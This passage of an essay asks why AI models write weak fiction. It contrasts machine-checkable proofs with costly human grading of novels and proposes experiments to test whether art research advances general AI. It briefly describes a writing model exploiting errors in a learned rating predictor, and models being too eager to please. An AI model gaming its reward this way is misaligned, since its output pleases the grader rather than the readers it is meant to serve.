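3. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make accepted attempts more likely.
4. The model tries again, often millions of times, on harder and harder problems.

A proof doesn't have to look familiar to pass the checker, so a bizarre step that works earns the same reward as a conventional one. McCarthy and colleagues described this kind of problem in 1955, calling a problem "well-defined" if a machine could test whether a proposed answer was valid.

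With a novel, the first problem comes at step 2. In *Four usages of loss in AI*, TurnTrout used "write good novels" as an example of a goal that developers can state without knowing what it would mean for a training score to match it. One commenter pointed out that computing such a score takes as long as several people need to read the book. Suppose a checker needs one second per proof, and three readers need ten hours each per novel. One computer could then grade 100,000 proofs in about 28 hours, but grading 100,000 novels would take 3 million hours of reading, or a year's work for about 1,500 people.

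Developers can reduce this cost by training a second model to predict readers' ratings and using it to grade the writing. A commenter on TurnTrout's post sketched an elaborate version, in which one model would predict the reviews and dissertations a novel would receive and another would predict how favourable people would find them. The commenter doubted that this would produce good novels with consistent plots. Such a predictor can also make mistakes, and the writing model learns to exploit them because it gets the reward whether or not a person would have liked the book.

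Quick judgments are also a problem because a rater with fifty stories to get through may well reward a flashy phrase that might annoy someone reading the story a second time. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* discusses the blogger Nostalgebraist's complaint that DeepSeek's language model R1 crammed its fiction with "eyeball kicks", phrases that impress a reader at first glance. The examples also include a phrase from the Mila story, "emotions dyed and draped over sentences". Another of TurnTrout's commenters thought that readers would have to reflect for years before their ratings could train a model to write great novels, because it often takes that long to see that a book has moved a person or a culture.

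Readers also disagree, and averaging their ratings favours the familiar. Suppose ten people rate two endings for a story. All ten give the conventional ending 7 out of 10. Three think the strange ending is the best they have ever read and give it 10, while the other seven give it 4. The conventional ending averages 7 and the strange one 5.8, so training makes the model more likely to write conventional endings. Over many rounds, the model will stop writing endings that a few readers would have loved. The average is usually a good guide because most strange endings are bad, but it fails in the rare cases that matter most for great art.

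Developers don't have to use the average. They could train a model to please a few demanding critics, who tend to agree with one another more than general readers do. They could also skip ratings and fine-tune a model on the work of admired authors, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did, but such a model learns the kinds of greatness that already exist.

Humour is a useful check on this explanation because people can judge a joke in seconds. programmerraja's *AI insights* reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy attributes models' stale jokes, such as the one about not trusting atoms because they make everything up, to the same lack of a clear reward. Yet a company could collect a million ratings of jokes for a modest sum. If models still tell bad jokes, either companies haven't thought better jokes worth the money, or models lack something besides ratings.

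### Off the path, or a missing ability

The same two possibilities apply to literature. One is that work on great art does not lead toward general AI. Laboratories train their models on work that is easy to check and that customers will pay for, and the models become more general without learning to write great novels. OpenAI's decision to drop Sora after Altman told staff to give up "side quests" fits this reading. The same would be true if good writing needed experience that scaling could not supply. Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* argues that it does, and that a computer "can only read the cookbook". Either way, an AGI might write dull novels, and research on art would have done little to help build it.

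The gap may instead reflect an ability that models still lack. Novelists learn to write without anything like a proof checker, relying on a few opinions from friends and editors, which often conflict, and on their own sense that a page isn't working. Much other human work is like this, including running a school, bringing up a child and choosing a research question. A machine that needs quick and certain feedback to become excellent at anything would be missing an important part of general intelligence.

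Axios reported a related worry from Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, that models won't push the boundaries of science because they are too eager to please people. The year's results in mathematics show that he was too pessimistic, at least where a checker can replace people's approval. Machine Learning Street Talk reports that Hassabis has divided AI creativity into interpolation, extrapolation and invention. On this second reading, models might extrapolate a long way when a checker can test their steps, but still be unable to invent without one. Research on art would then contribute to general AI, because developers would have to find a way for models to learn without a checker.

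To find out which interpretation is right, a laboratory could start by giving a model better feedback. Critics would read the model's short stories and reread them three months later, and the laboratory would train the model on the second verdicts. With 10,000 stories, three critics per story and half an hour per reading, this would take 30,000 hours, or about 1,000 hours each for 30 critics. Other critics could then compare the trained model's stories with the best human ones without knowing which were which. If the model's stories soon ranked with the best, it had mainly lacked good feedback. If they became competent and then stopped improving, even with careful verdicts, it probably lacked something else.

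The missing ability might be specific to art or might affect many kinds of work. To tell which, researchers could look at other tasks that nobody can check quickly. Choosing which conjectures to work on is one such task in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a conjecture is worth a century of effort. If models posed problems as fruitful as Riemann's and still wrote lifeless stories, their weakness would be specific to art, as *Infinite midwit* implies. If they were also poor at choosing problems, planning lessons and judging other people's plans, the missing ability would be general.

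The contribution claim needs a different experiment. Researchers could train one copy of a model on fiction, using the critics' verdicts, and another copy on an equal amount of something unrelated to art, such as legal drafting. They would then test both on tasks neither had practised, such as managing a long project or learning an unfamiliar game. They would need the second copy because almost any extra training might help a little. If the copy trained on fiction did clearly better, and other laboratories got the same result, that would be good evidence that work on art leads toward general AI.
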